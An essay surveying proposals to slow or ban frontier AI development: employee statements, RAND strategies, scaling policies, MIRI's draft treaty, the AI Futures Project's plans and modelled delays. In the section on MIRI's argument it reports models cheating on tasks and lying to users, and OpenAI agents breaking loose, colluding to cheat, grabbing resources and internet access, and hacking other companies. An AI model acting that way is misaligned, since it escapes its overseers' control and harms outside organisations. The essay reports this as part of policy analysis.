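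The signatories had different reasons for supporting it:

- Ball did not know whether a slowdown would ever be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for one.
- Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wanted democratic processes, rather than individual companies, to decide the pace, and thought that the public first needed more information about what the companies were doing.
- Leo Gao, also of OpenAI, wrote that people had to coordinate a slowdown in order to survive.
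- Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, thought that the world might soon urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban.
- John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

Ball later explained that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. He and Carroll could sign the same request even though such a slowdown is very far from an indefinite ban.

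Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the danger of superintelligence, welcomed the statement as progress but thought it badly understated the problem. He would have preferred it to mention an option to stop before automated AI research got out of control. Mowshowitz agreed that this wording was better, but thought the statement would have lost many signatures if it had used the word "stop". He supported the final text because it let people prepare for a slowdown without first agreeing on how great the danger was.

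### Keeping options open

The research organisation RAND has made a similar argument for the US government. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and signed the employees' statement, summarises the RAND paper in *Import AI 473* (2026). The paper recommends a "Freedom of Action" strategy. RAND argues that nobody yet knows which long-term strategy will be best, so the United States should spend money now to keep several available. It should invest in AI safety, help society prepare for disruption, and develop ways to monitor frontier AI and verify international agreements. It should also adapt its national security institutions and help citizens, firms and governments respond to crises.

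The paper compares seven strategies. At one extreme, the government relies on markets and rapid development to produce safety as a by-product. At the other, countries agree to a verifiable global halt above set thresholds, or the United States stops its own frontier development and uses force if necessary to prevent development elsewhere. A strategy called "Preparedness" comes closest to the measures of 2026, with voluntary commitments, independent evaluation and incident reporting. The choice depends on five uncertainties:

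| Open question | If the answer is yes | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI close to the point where its dangers outweigh its benefits? | Buying time and building defences become more attractive | The case for faster development gets stronger |
| Can people and advanced AI coexist stably? | Building and using advanced AI makes more sense | Restraining AI or protecting civilisation in other ways makes more sense |
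| Can people cooperate to restrain development? | Cooperative limits are available | Restraint requires more coercion |
| Can one country gain a decisive lead? | The United States might sensibly act alone if it can keep the lead | No country can use AI to dictate terms to the rest |
| Can technology controls suppress AI programmes? | Deterrence is possible | Some developers can continue while others hold back |

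This is a strong argument for tools such as verification, which would be useful for a short slowdown and essential for a lasting ban. It is a weaker argument for waiting to choose, because some options may not remain available. For example, if AI systems start improving themselves quickly, governments could lose the chance to agree on a halt before deciding whether they want one.

Keeping options open does not necessarily mean slowing down, either. In another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want to preserve decision-makers' long-term options, but their strategy does not restrict the pace of AI progress. It focuses on avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI development takes.

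### Scaling policies as an earlier form of pause

In October 2023, some researchers made a similar case for company scaling policies. Evan Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) takes its title from "responsible scaling policies", the name that supporters gave them. Hubinger already worked at Anthropic and had helped to draft its policy. He thought that calls for a pause were too vague for companies or governments to act on, and that anyone who wanted a pause should decide what would end it and write that condition into a scaling policy. He described one way in which the policies could lead to safety:

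1. Companies promise to stop building stronger models when tests find certain dangerous abilities, and to resume only after they meet targets for safety, alignment and security.
2. While models are still fairly weak, developers rely on tests of ability. These can establish, for example, that a model could not copy itself to other computers even if it tried.
3. Governments use the companies' promises as the basis for binding rules.
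4. Researchers learn to understand a model's inner workings well enough to rule out hidden dangerous aims.
5. Governments require developers to pass tests based on that understanding before they build anything that might be able to take over. Those that cannot pass have to stop.

Hubinger expected early successes to make later ones easier. Companies would more readily give up possible future profits than present ones, and governments would know what to do once 80% of companies had adopted a standard and the rest had not.

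Karnofsky supported scaling policies even though he would have preferred a worldwide pause, backed by regulation, that covered AI research and the production of specialised hardware. He put the chance of a world run by misaligned AI between 10% and 90% if developers continued roughly as they were. But he feared that campaigning for a full pause would produce a poor partial one. Hardware and algorithms might keep improving during a temporary ban on large training runs, so that progress would jump when the ban ended. Rules that relied on companies' honesty might drive out the most careful developers. He guessed that an American moratorium with broad public support would probably still do good, but that a weakly enforced executive order, which the next president was likely to cancel, would do harm.

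Karnofsky thought scaling policies were a compromise that people with very different estimates of the danger could accept. He also wrote that the policies were not enough without regulation, which he said should almost certainly be stricter than the companies' own rules. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

The first part of Hubinger's plan has partly happened. When he wrote, only Anthropic had published a policy that promised to stop development under certain conditions. By 2025, OpenAI and Meta had made similar promises, as Senator Sanders reminded them in an August 2026 letter, but Anthropic later dropped its pledge. The "critical" level in OpenAI's rules contributed to that company's summer slowdown, which suggests that such thresholds can affect what a company does. Mowshowitz approved of the precautions,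 but noted that OpenAI was not interested in an extended pause and still intended to push for Astra's release.

Progress on binding rules has been much slower. In early 2025, a reader reviewing Hubinger's post saw no likely way to get 80% of companies to adopt reasonable policies soon, or to turn those policies into lasting law even if they did. The reader added that Anthropic had not set out requirements for AI Safety Level 4, a stricter level of protection for more dangerous models. Hubinger later rejected a similar criticism, pointing out that Anthropic's policy did specify which abilities would trigger that level and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 for them. Both points can be true, because a company can decide when it will need stronger protection before it decides what that protection will be. Some American states have since passed frontier safety laws, but the voluntary White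 House accord does not require a company to stop at any level of capability.

Hubinger's plan also needed reliable tests of what a model would try to do, and he wrote in 2023 that nobody yet knew how to run them. A Google DeepMind employee who signed the July 2026 statement under the name Xerxes similarly wrote that researchers could test whether an AI behaved well, but could not yet test whether it would keep doing so when it mattered.

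## The case that only binding limits are enough

Hubinger's 2023 plan ended with governments ordering unsafe developers to stop. Other people who fear extinction think enforceable limits have to come first, because a company can drop its promise and its rivals aren't bound by it. They disagree about what the limits should allow. Yudkowsky, Soares and their colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) want to ban all work towards superintelligence until researchers know how to build it safely, which could take decades. The campaign group ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also call for bans. The AI Futures Project would let development continue, but far more slowly, under a deal that the United States and China could each verify.

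### The argument for prohibition

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The title leaves out an important condition. "It" means a superintelligence that somebody builds with methods and understanding at all like today's. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, break MIRI's case into five steps:

1. AI progress will not stop at human level. In the board game Go, programs went within a year from losing to every professional to beating all of them.
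2. A superintelligence will very probably pursue goals.
3. Those goals will very probably be the wrong ones.
4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.
5. Governments can still prevent the catastrophe if their policies are aggressive enough.

Much of the dispute is about why a superintelligence's goals would be wrong. Many different goals could lead a model to the same good behaviour during training. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that nobody can edit a model's weights to give it a chosen goal. As evidence of the problem, they cite models that already cheat on tasks and lie to users despite their developers' best efforts. These failures show that present methods give imperfect control, but they are far from showing that a superintelligence's goals would be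 lethal. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, say they are offering general intuitions about the difficulty of alignment, not a full defence.

They also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people could not recover from a failure. This directly challenges Amodei's hope of learning how to build AI safely by studying today's models. Studying those models for longer may not help much if the most important problems do not exist in them yet.

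On this view, slowing down mostly just delays the disaster. MIRI (2025) applied the same reasoning to a much stricter arrangement than any company has offered, in which a single project under tight international controls does all frontier development and every other project is illegal. It still thought that by far the most likely result was "that we all die". Extra time would help only if researchers used it to find a working method for making superintelligence safe before anyone built it.

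In a debate in August 2026, Yudkowsky suggested that current human institutions, or ones much like them, could not align superintelligence, according to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026). His opponent, Geoffrey Irving, signalled strong disagreement. Irving has worked at several AI labs and at the UK's AI Security Institute, so knowing the technical problem well does not by itself lead people to Yudkowsky's conclusion.

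According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), written a year after the book came out, Anthropic had stumbled on hacking ability to match a national government's by March 2026. Agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, and by July they were hacking other companies. The agents worked together to cheat on tasks and to gain resources and internet access, and they chose leaders and put pressure on one another. This supports the claim that training can produce organised behaviour that no developer wanted. However, OpenAI could still stop its agents and study what had gone wrong, and MIRI's argument is about systems that nobody would have the chance to stop and study.

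Soares has not become more hopeful. In October he said there was a better than even chance that humanity has less than ten years left, and that he had not added to his retirement savings in a decade, according to Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*. A month earlier, in *How to Stop AI From Killing Humanity*, Soares (2026) had called everyone's death "the most likely outcome", a weaker claim than the one in the book's title. He thought the still weaker claim that rushing to build superintelligence carries at least a 10% chance of extinction had become mainstream among AI researchers.

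### How much depends on near-certainty

The most common complaint about the book is that it claims too much. Even the sympathetic reviewer in *Book Review* would add "probably" before "dies". Kraus (2025) makes the same complaint in the title of *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

William MacAskill, a philosopher who writes about humanity's long-term future, took this further in a short review, calling the proposed ban extremely unlikely. He also warned that a badly designed ban could do harm, because stopping the leading developers would give the others time to catch up. Rob Bensinger of MIRI wrote *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MacAskill responded with a fuller account of his views.

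MacAskill thinks the risk of an AI takeover is high but not extremely high, and gives a range of 1% to 40%. He favours pursuing many technical and political measures that each help a little, which he calls an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach. These include ways to slow down the period when AI automates AI research, and he supports government monitoring of computing power. He is much less sure about slowing AI today, and leans towards thinking faster progress now is mildly good, partly because society would recognise the danger sooner.

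MacAskill also worries about how the book's message affects people who might otherwise help. He recalled failing to persuade someone who could have doubled philanthropic funding for AI safety, because this person took "AI safety" to mean stopping AI development and thought that was silly. MacAskill guessed that Yudkowsky's TIME article was a big part of the reason. This is only one anecdote, but it shows how demanding a ban could reduce support for smaller measures.

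MacAskill asked how MIRI could be sure that smaller measures would fail. If MIRI thinks current alignment work is insufficient, he asked, how can anyone be so confident that it will stay insufficient, even with help from near-human-level AI and extra time provided by other safeguards? A commenter asked in reply how MacAskill's small measures would ever add up to several decades of delay, or to an AI that does not kill everyone.

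Bensinger later conceded that he had misread MacAskill as fairly relaxed about the danger. By then he thought they agreed on most of what mattered for policy, such as the value of monitoring computing power and the possible need for a halt. He considered these points far more important than whether the risk was 20% to 50% or higher. Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, replied that the book built its case around near-certain death and failed to justify that claim, so critics were entitled to respond to it.

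MIRI's policy argument does not require extinction to be nearly certain. Scher and colleagues write that even a 10% chance is unacceptable, since the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. But a 10% risk justifies a worldwide halt only if less drastic measures cannot reduce it to an acceptable level, and MacAskill says he knows nobody who believes both that the risk is 10% and that such measures cannot reduce it enough. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much these measures can achieve. If they halved a 40% risk, almost nobody would tolerate the remaining 20%. If they halved a 1% risk, 0.5% would remain, and many people would hesitate to accept the sacrifices a halt would require.

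Of the measures less drastic than binding limits, AI companies rely most on automated alignment research. Scher and colleagues doubt that it will be enough. They argue that an AI system weak enough to be safe may be too weak to solve the alignment problem, and that one strong enough to solve it may itself be misaligned. They accept that the plan might work if companies became much more cautious, but call it "an irresponsible gamble".

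### What the campaigners want governments to ban

The best-known call for a ban on developing superintelligence is the Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement, under which the ban could be lifted only with scientific consensus and public support. People can sign it without accepting MIRI's estimate of the danger. The statement does not specify how governments would recognise work on superintelligence before anyone had built it, or what they would do about a country that refused to join.

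In *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), campaigners drafted a treaty for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, enforced by a compute cap. The draft borrows from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

Miotti (2026), the founder of ControlAI, argues in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* that governments should act now instead of waiting for "another warning shot". Waiting makes sense if accidents get worse gradually and people learn from each one. Scher and colleagues give a reason to doubt that this will happen: researchers cannot reliably predict when a model will develop dangerous abilities.

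The Future of Life Institute has made demands about national law as well. On 24 September 2026 its president, Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, welcomed the calls for pacing that world leaders had made at the United Nations that week, but thought they fell short. He wanted every country to do four things:

- require licences, so that companies have to guarantee that a system is safe and controllable before they develop it and again before they release it;
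- make companies liable for harm, with criminal liability for executives if the harm is significant;
- halt the development of the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement;
- exclude companies from the market if they cannot meet basic safety requirements.

A country could adopt this list without waiting for a treaty. Market exclusion would also pressure foreign companies, but only those that need the country's customers. A developer that uses its best models in-house could ignore the exclusion. The halt to recursive self-improvement would matter most for extinction risk, but a single country can enforce it only on its own territory.

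### MIRI's draft agreement

MIRI's Technical Governance Team has gone furthest in specifying what a prohibition would require. The draft by Scher and colleagues has fifteen articles, which MIRI's *Summary* (2026) condenses. It limits training by the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic calculations that chips perform, and measures chips in units of the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI. Scher and colleagues describe the draft's numbers as their best guesses.

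| Activity | Threshold | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Training below those limits | Above 10²² FLOP | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Keeping connected AI chips outside a monitored facility | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Banned |

**Purpose and control (Articles I to III).** Members may not develop superintelligence or allow anyone under their jurisdiction to do so. They must also assist, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to prevent it elsewhere. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence, so inspectors would not have to prove a developer's intent. The United States and China form an Executive Council, which can act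 only when both agree. A technical body under the council runs the inspections and updates the thresholds. In an emergency, its director can change the thresholds immediately, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it.

Under Article IV, a developer must report its code, data and expected computing power before starting a training run in the monitored range. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and the developer may use only methods on an approved list. The technical body can pause the run if something worrying appears. It can also grant exemptions for work such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above the main limit.

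These limits are low. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The ceiling is less than a tenth of the computing power used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 (over 10²⁵ FLOP), the model the 2023 letter used as its threshold. MIRI chose cautious figures because nobody knows how much training is dangerous. A commenter objected that if superintelligence needed only 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a day of computing on one H100, no government could realistically enforce a limit.

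Under Articles V to VII, each country has 120 days to find its larger clusters of AI chips and move them into declared facilities. It must update its register of these clusters at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors also track new chips through the supply chain, which depends on a few companies such as Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch equipment maker ASML. If inspectors cannot verify what the chips in a facility are doing, the facility must close.

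The limit on chips makes the limit on training harder to evade. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would need about a week to do 10²² FLOP and about two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone trying to exceed the training limit in secret would have to wait a long time or gather enough chips to attract attention.

**Research (Articles VIII and IX).** Better algorithms would gradually undo this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take 1/27 as much in three years, or about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100s could finish that training in under a month.

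The draft therefore restricts research into more efficient AI chips, training spread over many locations, and methods that would greatly improve general-purpose models. The technical body would supervise some of this work and ban the rest. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Each country would set up an agency to enforce the rules, partly by interviewing researchers. Scher and colleagues think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the restricted research. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea.

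Articles X to XII cover information and enforcement. Members can request inspections at short notice, and whistleblowers get protected ways to report violations. The United States and China also use their own intelligence services. A country has five days to answer an accusation. If the council confirms a violation, it can require extra monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions.

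Members may go further if there is credible evidence that somebody is trying to build superintelligence. They may impose trade restrictions or, in extreme cases, carry out targeted cyber or military attacks. They must explain their reasons publicly, limit the harm to others, and stop when the dangerous work stops. This also applies to countries outside the agreement. MIRI argues that not every country needs to join, as long as the coalition controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing.

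**Changes and withdrawal (Articles XIII to XV).** The technical body tests new models to see whether the thresholds are still low enough, and normally keeps the detailed results secret. Members review the agreement every three years. A country that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and cooperate while the others make sure it does not keep the means to build superintelligence.

MIRI does not expect countries to adopt all this at once. Its staged version starts with a joint promise not to use AI for attacks on critical infrastructure and works up to verified limits on training.

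Part of the draft may already be out of date, because it concentrates on training new models. Scher and colleagues wanted to stop before AI could do a substantial share of AI development, since after that point governments would also have to control how people use existing models. By September 2026, Amodei was reporting that AI had drastically sped up the development of its successors, so an agreement that began now would probably need the more intrusive controls that Scher and colleagues had hoped to avoid.

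### Whether a ban could become permanent or open to abuse

The draft's restrictions are meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might lift them once alignment researchers had a years-long record of success and agreed on which methods work, and once there were strong controls on misuse and a cautious, globally monitored project to carry development forward. Governments could add other conditions, such as solutions to mass unemployment. Scher and colleagues expect the halt might last decades, though they accept that even five years could reduce the risk substantially.

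None of these conditions ends the ban automatically. Fundamental changes need the agreement of the whole Executive Council, so either the United States or China could keep the restrictions in place after the other was satisfied. A country could leave, but it would lose its capacity to build superintelligence in doing so, and its former partners could then act against it as an outsider. Leaving would be deliberately hard, because an easy exit would let a country wait for a convenient moment and race ahead. But a mistaken or self-interested refusal to lift the ban could prolong it for a very long time. Countries could also dispute whether conditions such as scientific consensus had been met, since a few determined sceptics may be enough to deny that a consensus exists.

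Abuse is a more immediate worry, because officials would be tracking chips, watching training runs and questioning researchers, and a government could turn those powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history. To limit abuse, they propose keeping each enforcement power narrow, having several countries oversee its use, and being as open as possible.

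This reply is persuasive for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but a person who thinks it is fifty years away would be accepting new surveillance now to prevent a distant danger. The reply also gives little detail about how the council would work. The council would give an authoritarian government a veto over the technical body's decisions and an on-site inspector with the power to refuse a training run in the United States. Inspections could also expose sensitive information, as Scher and colleagues admit.

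### The AI Futures Project's plans

The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants a binding agreement between the United States and China, but would use it to manage the development of superintelligence. Its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had two endings, human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. In July 2026, the group published *AI 2040*, which describes its recommended course, Plan A. In that scenario, decisive action by the two governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

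The core of Plan A is an arms control deal. The two governments regulate frontier development together, so neither has to fear that the other will cut corners and race ahead, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*. They ban runaway self-improvement and spend about a decade on alignment. During that time, several companies in several countries keep developing stronger AI, slowly and under supervision, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The group also wants to use the extra years to work on problems such as mass job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies or countries.

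Life during this slowdown would still change very quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* describes economic growth "roughly doubling every year" and only 8% of people in the United States having paid work by the mid-2030s. Kokotajlo told Semafor that the group's members were "not exactly de-growthers" and that people had to avoid the risks to enjoy the growth.

Plan A keeps more of AI's benefits than MIRI's draft and gives alignment researchers stronger models to study. But each new model also brings developers closer to the point where a failure would be irreversible, and nobody knows where that point is. MIRI's draft tries to avoid this danger. If MIRI is right that even one tightly controlled project would probably kill everyone, then Plan A works only if ten years is long enough and the supervisors recognise when to stop. *AI 2040* does not test either condition,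 because it is a scenario and can have alignment research succeed by assumption.

The two groups are closer than this suggests, because the AI Futures Project would accept either kind of agreement. Lifland describes the steps it wants the United States to take:

1. Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious.
2. Try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. This could be Plan A or a stricter Plan S, for which Lifland links to MIRI's draft agreement.
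3. Resume development only if the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race to superintelligence whatever happens.

The third step is Plan B, in which the United States would develop AI as slowly as it could without losing to China, while trying to slow China down by other means. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) groups Plan B with other fallbacks for a world in which the race continues, and thinks people should prepare for such a world even while working for a global pause.

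Plan B, the fallback, needs an American lead, and pausing before the talks would use that lead up. In late 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is still roughly right, negotiators would have only a few months before Plan B became much harder, and a Chinese government that wanted to catch up could drag out the talks. But if American companies kept going at full speed, an American offer to slow down would not be very convincing.

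Lifland raises the same concern about the American lead in the group's response to Amodei's second essay. He reads Amodei as believing that a mostly domestic slowdown could make the risk very small, though Amodei does not say so outright. Lifland thinks reducing the risk that far would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety, but he rejects the pause that Lifland would use to start that coordination.

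Lifland still calls the essay a step in the right direction, and he supports Amodei's proposals for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. He also agrees that the government should be able to block the training or use of a dangerous model, though he expects bitter arguments over which models are too dangerous. Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for much stronger models, compared with the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Lifland likes the idea but wants a longer wait, because his group's model suggests that Amodei's would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months.

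Amodei and the AI Futures Project disagree more sharply over what should trigger a slowdown. Amodei would have the government block models whose abilities have grown faster than their safety and security. That would rely on something like a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap the computing power companies use for AI research. Lifland points out that the science of risk assessment is still too weak to settle disputes over which models are safe. A cap would slow every company down without requiring those disputes to be settled first.

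Amodei and Lifland also disagree about whether AI development should continue while the evidence on safety is unclear. Amodei's company, Anthropic, will keep developing AI unless it comes to believe that nobody can build it safely. Lifland wants governments to prevent existentially dangerous AI until people know, with high confidence, how to make it safe.

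## How much time the measures buy and how much is needed

Amodei and Lifland both want more time for alignment research, so the value of a slowdown depends on how much time it gains and how much the research needs. The AI Futures Project has estimated in some detail how much time slowdowns would gain. It estimates that the two Anthropic announced in November would delay dangerous AI by days or weeks. Short of a full pause, it expects only a limit on research computing to gain about a year, and none of the companies has promised one. Estimates of how much time alignment research needs range from a year or two to decades, and they rest on much less evidence.

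### What each measure slows and what it leaves running

AI research needs both labour and computing power. Researchers, who now include AI agents, think of ideas and write the code to test them, and computers run the tests. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses an equation from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, to describe how the two combine:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

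The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling labour alone speeds up progress by about 46%, and doubling computing power alone by about 37%.

A waiting period reduces research labour, because the developer's newest model is not yet allowed to help design later ones. Human researchers and older models keep working, and experiments and training runs continue. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the waiting period "a control rod that limits the speed of the AI automation loop". Gould and Bostock point out that the older model is usually only slightly behind, so the developer loses little by going without the new one. For example, if the new model would make research labour 10% more productive, waiting for it slows progress by about 5%, by Greenblatt's equation.

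A pretraining delay postpones one large training run. The developer still runs experiments and trains existing models with reinforcement learning, and it can use the idle computing power for other work. By the time the run starts, the developer may also have found better training methods.

A compute cap can cover much more of the process. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes capping the share of a company's computing power that goes to capabilities research. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, preparing training data, training stronger models, and AI agents working on any of these. The company could keep serving customers, running safeguards against misuse and doing safety research, and the computing power freed by the cap would go to these activities.

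In Larsen and Dean's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19% for customers and 4% for research that adds little to capabilities. Capping capabilities research at 15% would cut its computing power by about three-quarters. If research labour stayed the same, progress would slow to roughly half its old speed, according to Greenblatt's equation. But AI agents also need chips, so the cap could reduce research labour too. If labour shrank in the same proportion, progress would fall to about a quarter of its old speed.

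The effect of such a cap wears off because it limits the share of computing power used for research, while total computing power keeps growing. In *AI Takeoff*, the LessWrong user ronbodkin (2026) assumes that computing power grows by about 180% a year. At that rate, the example company would return to its original amount of research computing after about 17 months, unless regulators lowered the cap.

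### The estimated delays

The AI Futures Project tested these measures in its forecasting model, looking mainly at two milestones: the full automation of AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. Gould and Bostock used the same model to estimate their effect on superintelligence.

| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Under way at Anthropic | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
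| 14-day waiting period | Anthropic's experiment | About 2 weeks to automated AI research, 4 weeks to automated white-collar work and 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60 to 90 day waiting period | Amodei's proposal for a law | About 2 months to automated AI research and 3.5 to 5 months to automated white-collar work; 126 days to superintelligence for a 60-day wait |
| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean's proposal | Roughly a year to the intelligence explosion, the rapid acceleration they expect once AI does the research |

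The figures for the two automation milestones and the pretraining delay are medians, and Lifland stresses that the range around the waiting-period figures is wide. The waiting-period figures also depend on what he calls a generous assumption, that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model. Amodei proposed the longer wait only for models with "significantly greater capabilities", so the real delay would be shorter if a developer could use a series of slightly better models without waiting. But Amodei would let a government agency lengthen the wait substantially.

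A waiting period delays later milestones by more than earlier ones. A 14-day waiting period delays the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and superintelligence by more than five. The delay probably grows because each model that starts work late also makes its successor late, and because the quality of the AI researchers matters more once they do most of the research.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) slightly favors a compute cap over a waiting period. It concludes that combining them would be best, because a cap slows research immediately while a waiting period has more effect over the long term. The difference between them is small enough that campaigners should push for whichever is clearly easier to achieve. Another option is a freeze, under which a developer may never use models above a chosen level of capability for AI research.

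The AI Futures Project had already suggested much stricter versions in August. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) proposed a waiting period of perhaps nine months, which would also delay when an AI could sabotage research or align the next model to itself. Another option was to require companies to use at least 70% of their computing power for outside customers and 25% for published safety research, leaving at most 5% for everything else. As a stopgap, the paper suggested a full pause on improving frontier models, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers.

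Amodei had asked for an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not provide that much time, whether or not it would be enough. Lifland still thinks the 14-day wait is useful, partly because it lets Anthropic practise a technique that it could later apply more strictly.

### Why a pretraining delay buys so little

A complete six-week stop would make a real difference at the present speed of progress. METR measures progress by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026 it reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Six weeks is about 1.38 months, so a complete stop would leave time horizons lower than they would otherwise have been by

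1 − 2^(−1.38/3.6) ≈ 23%.

At the end of the six weeks, a model's time horizon would still be 24 hours instead of 31. If progress then resumed at its old rate, every later milestone would arrive six weeks late. The same stop would have had less effect in earlier years. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites a doubling time of seven months for 2019 to 2025. At that rate, a six-week stop would have left the time horizon about 13% shorter than it would otherwise have been.

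Anthropic stopped only one activity, and Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks postpones dangerous capabilities by two or three days. That delay corresponds to time horizons 1% to 2% lower. The company gets its new base model six weeks later, but its research continues in the meantime, so the model it starts training in January should be better than the one it would have started in November. Lifland thinks his group's model slightly underestimates the delay.

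Faster progress later may cancel out some of the delay. AI Impacts argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that a limit on training leads to a later burst of progress only if the limit ends suddenly and developers can catch up to where they would have been. Both conditions are plausible for a short pretraining delay, since the company sets the end date and keeps improving its methods during the delay. Catching up would be harder after a complete stop, because nobody would have run experiments in the meantime.

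In the passage StanislavKrym reproduced, Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was comparing the delay with Anthropic's lead. A delay can use up much of one company's lead and still do very little to postpone dangerous AI, so his description is compatible with Lifland's estimate.

### How fast progress is and how far to trust the model

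These estimates depend on how much AI is already speeding up its own development. The best evidence comes from METR, which spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口：超级AI研究员可能明年就来* (2026), METR combined the results of many tests, most of them with clear goals and checkable answers, into a single score. The score rose by roughly 15 points a year before October 2025 and roughly 29 points a year after that, about 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's estimates of this speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were.

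METR did not think that faster growth in training computing explained the change, but its public report omits the detailed evidence. It guessed that by October 2026 AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed. The forecasts depend heavily on that share. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The AI Futures Project uses that figure. Tadepalli puts AI's share below 50%, which would bring the figure under 1.45. He argues that Anthropic had good reason to buy more research computing as AI made its researchers more productive, and that the extra computing caused much of the speedup.

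The AI Futures Project's model turns such figures into dates. It estimates how much effective compute (computing power combined with better algorithms) AI needs to reach each milestone, then simulates how automation speeds up later research. The first milestone is an AI that does all of a leading company's coding. The forecasters originally used METR's time horizons to decide how much effective compute that would take, but nobody knows what time horizon amounts to full automation of coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers. The forecasters can test a policy such as a waiting period by running the model with and without it and comparing the dates.

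The model's forecasts have moved a long way, first later and then earlier. *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025) forecast full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous models had. METR's report then surprised the forecasters. Even the most aggressive version of the model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up of 1.7 times or more by November 2026, according to Lifland, Halstead and colleagues in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect the full automation of AI research in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI can do all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%.

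Other models give later dates. In February, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found two main sources of uncertainty: how to measure progress in algorithms, and how much real work a given amount of effective compute can automate. It came out before METR's findings about Anthropic. ronbodkin's model from November includes those findings and still puts the automation of nearly all white-collar work in February 2029. It assumes that AI improves slowly at judging whether a good test result reflects real value, since this judgement is hard to train. When ronbodkin assumes faster improvement, as the AI Futures Project does, the date moves 20 months earlier, to June 2027, a far larger change than any proposed waiting period would make.

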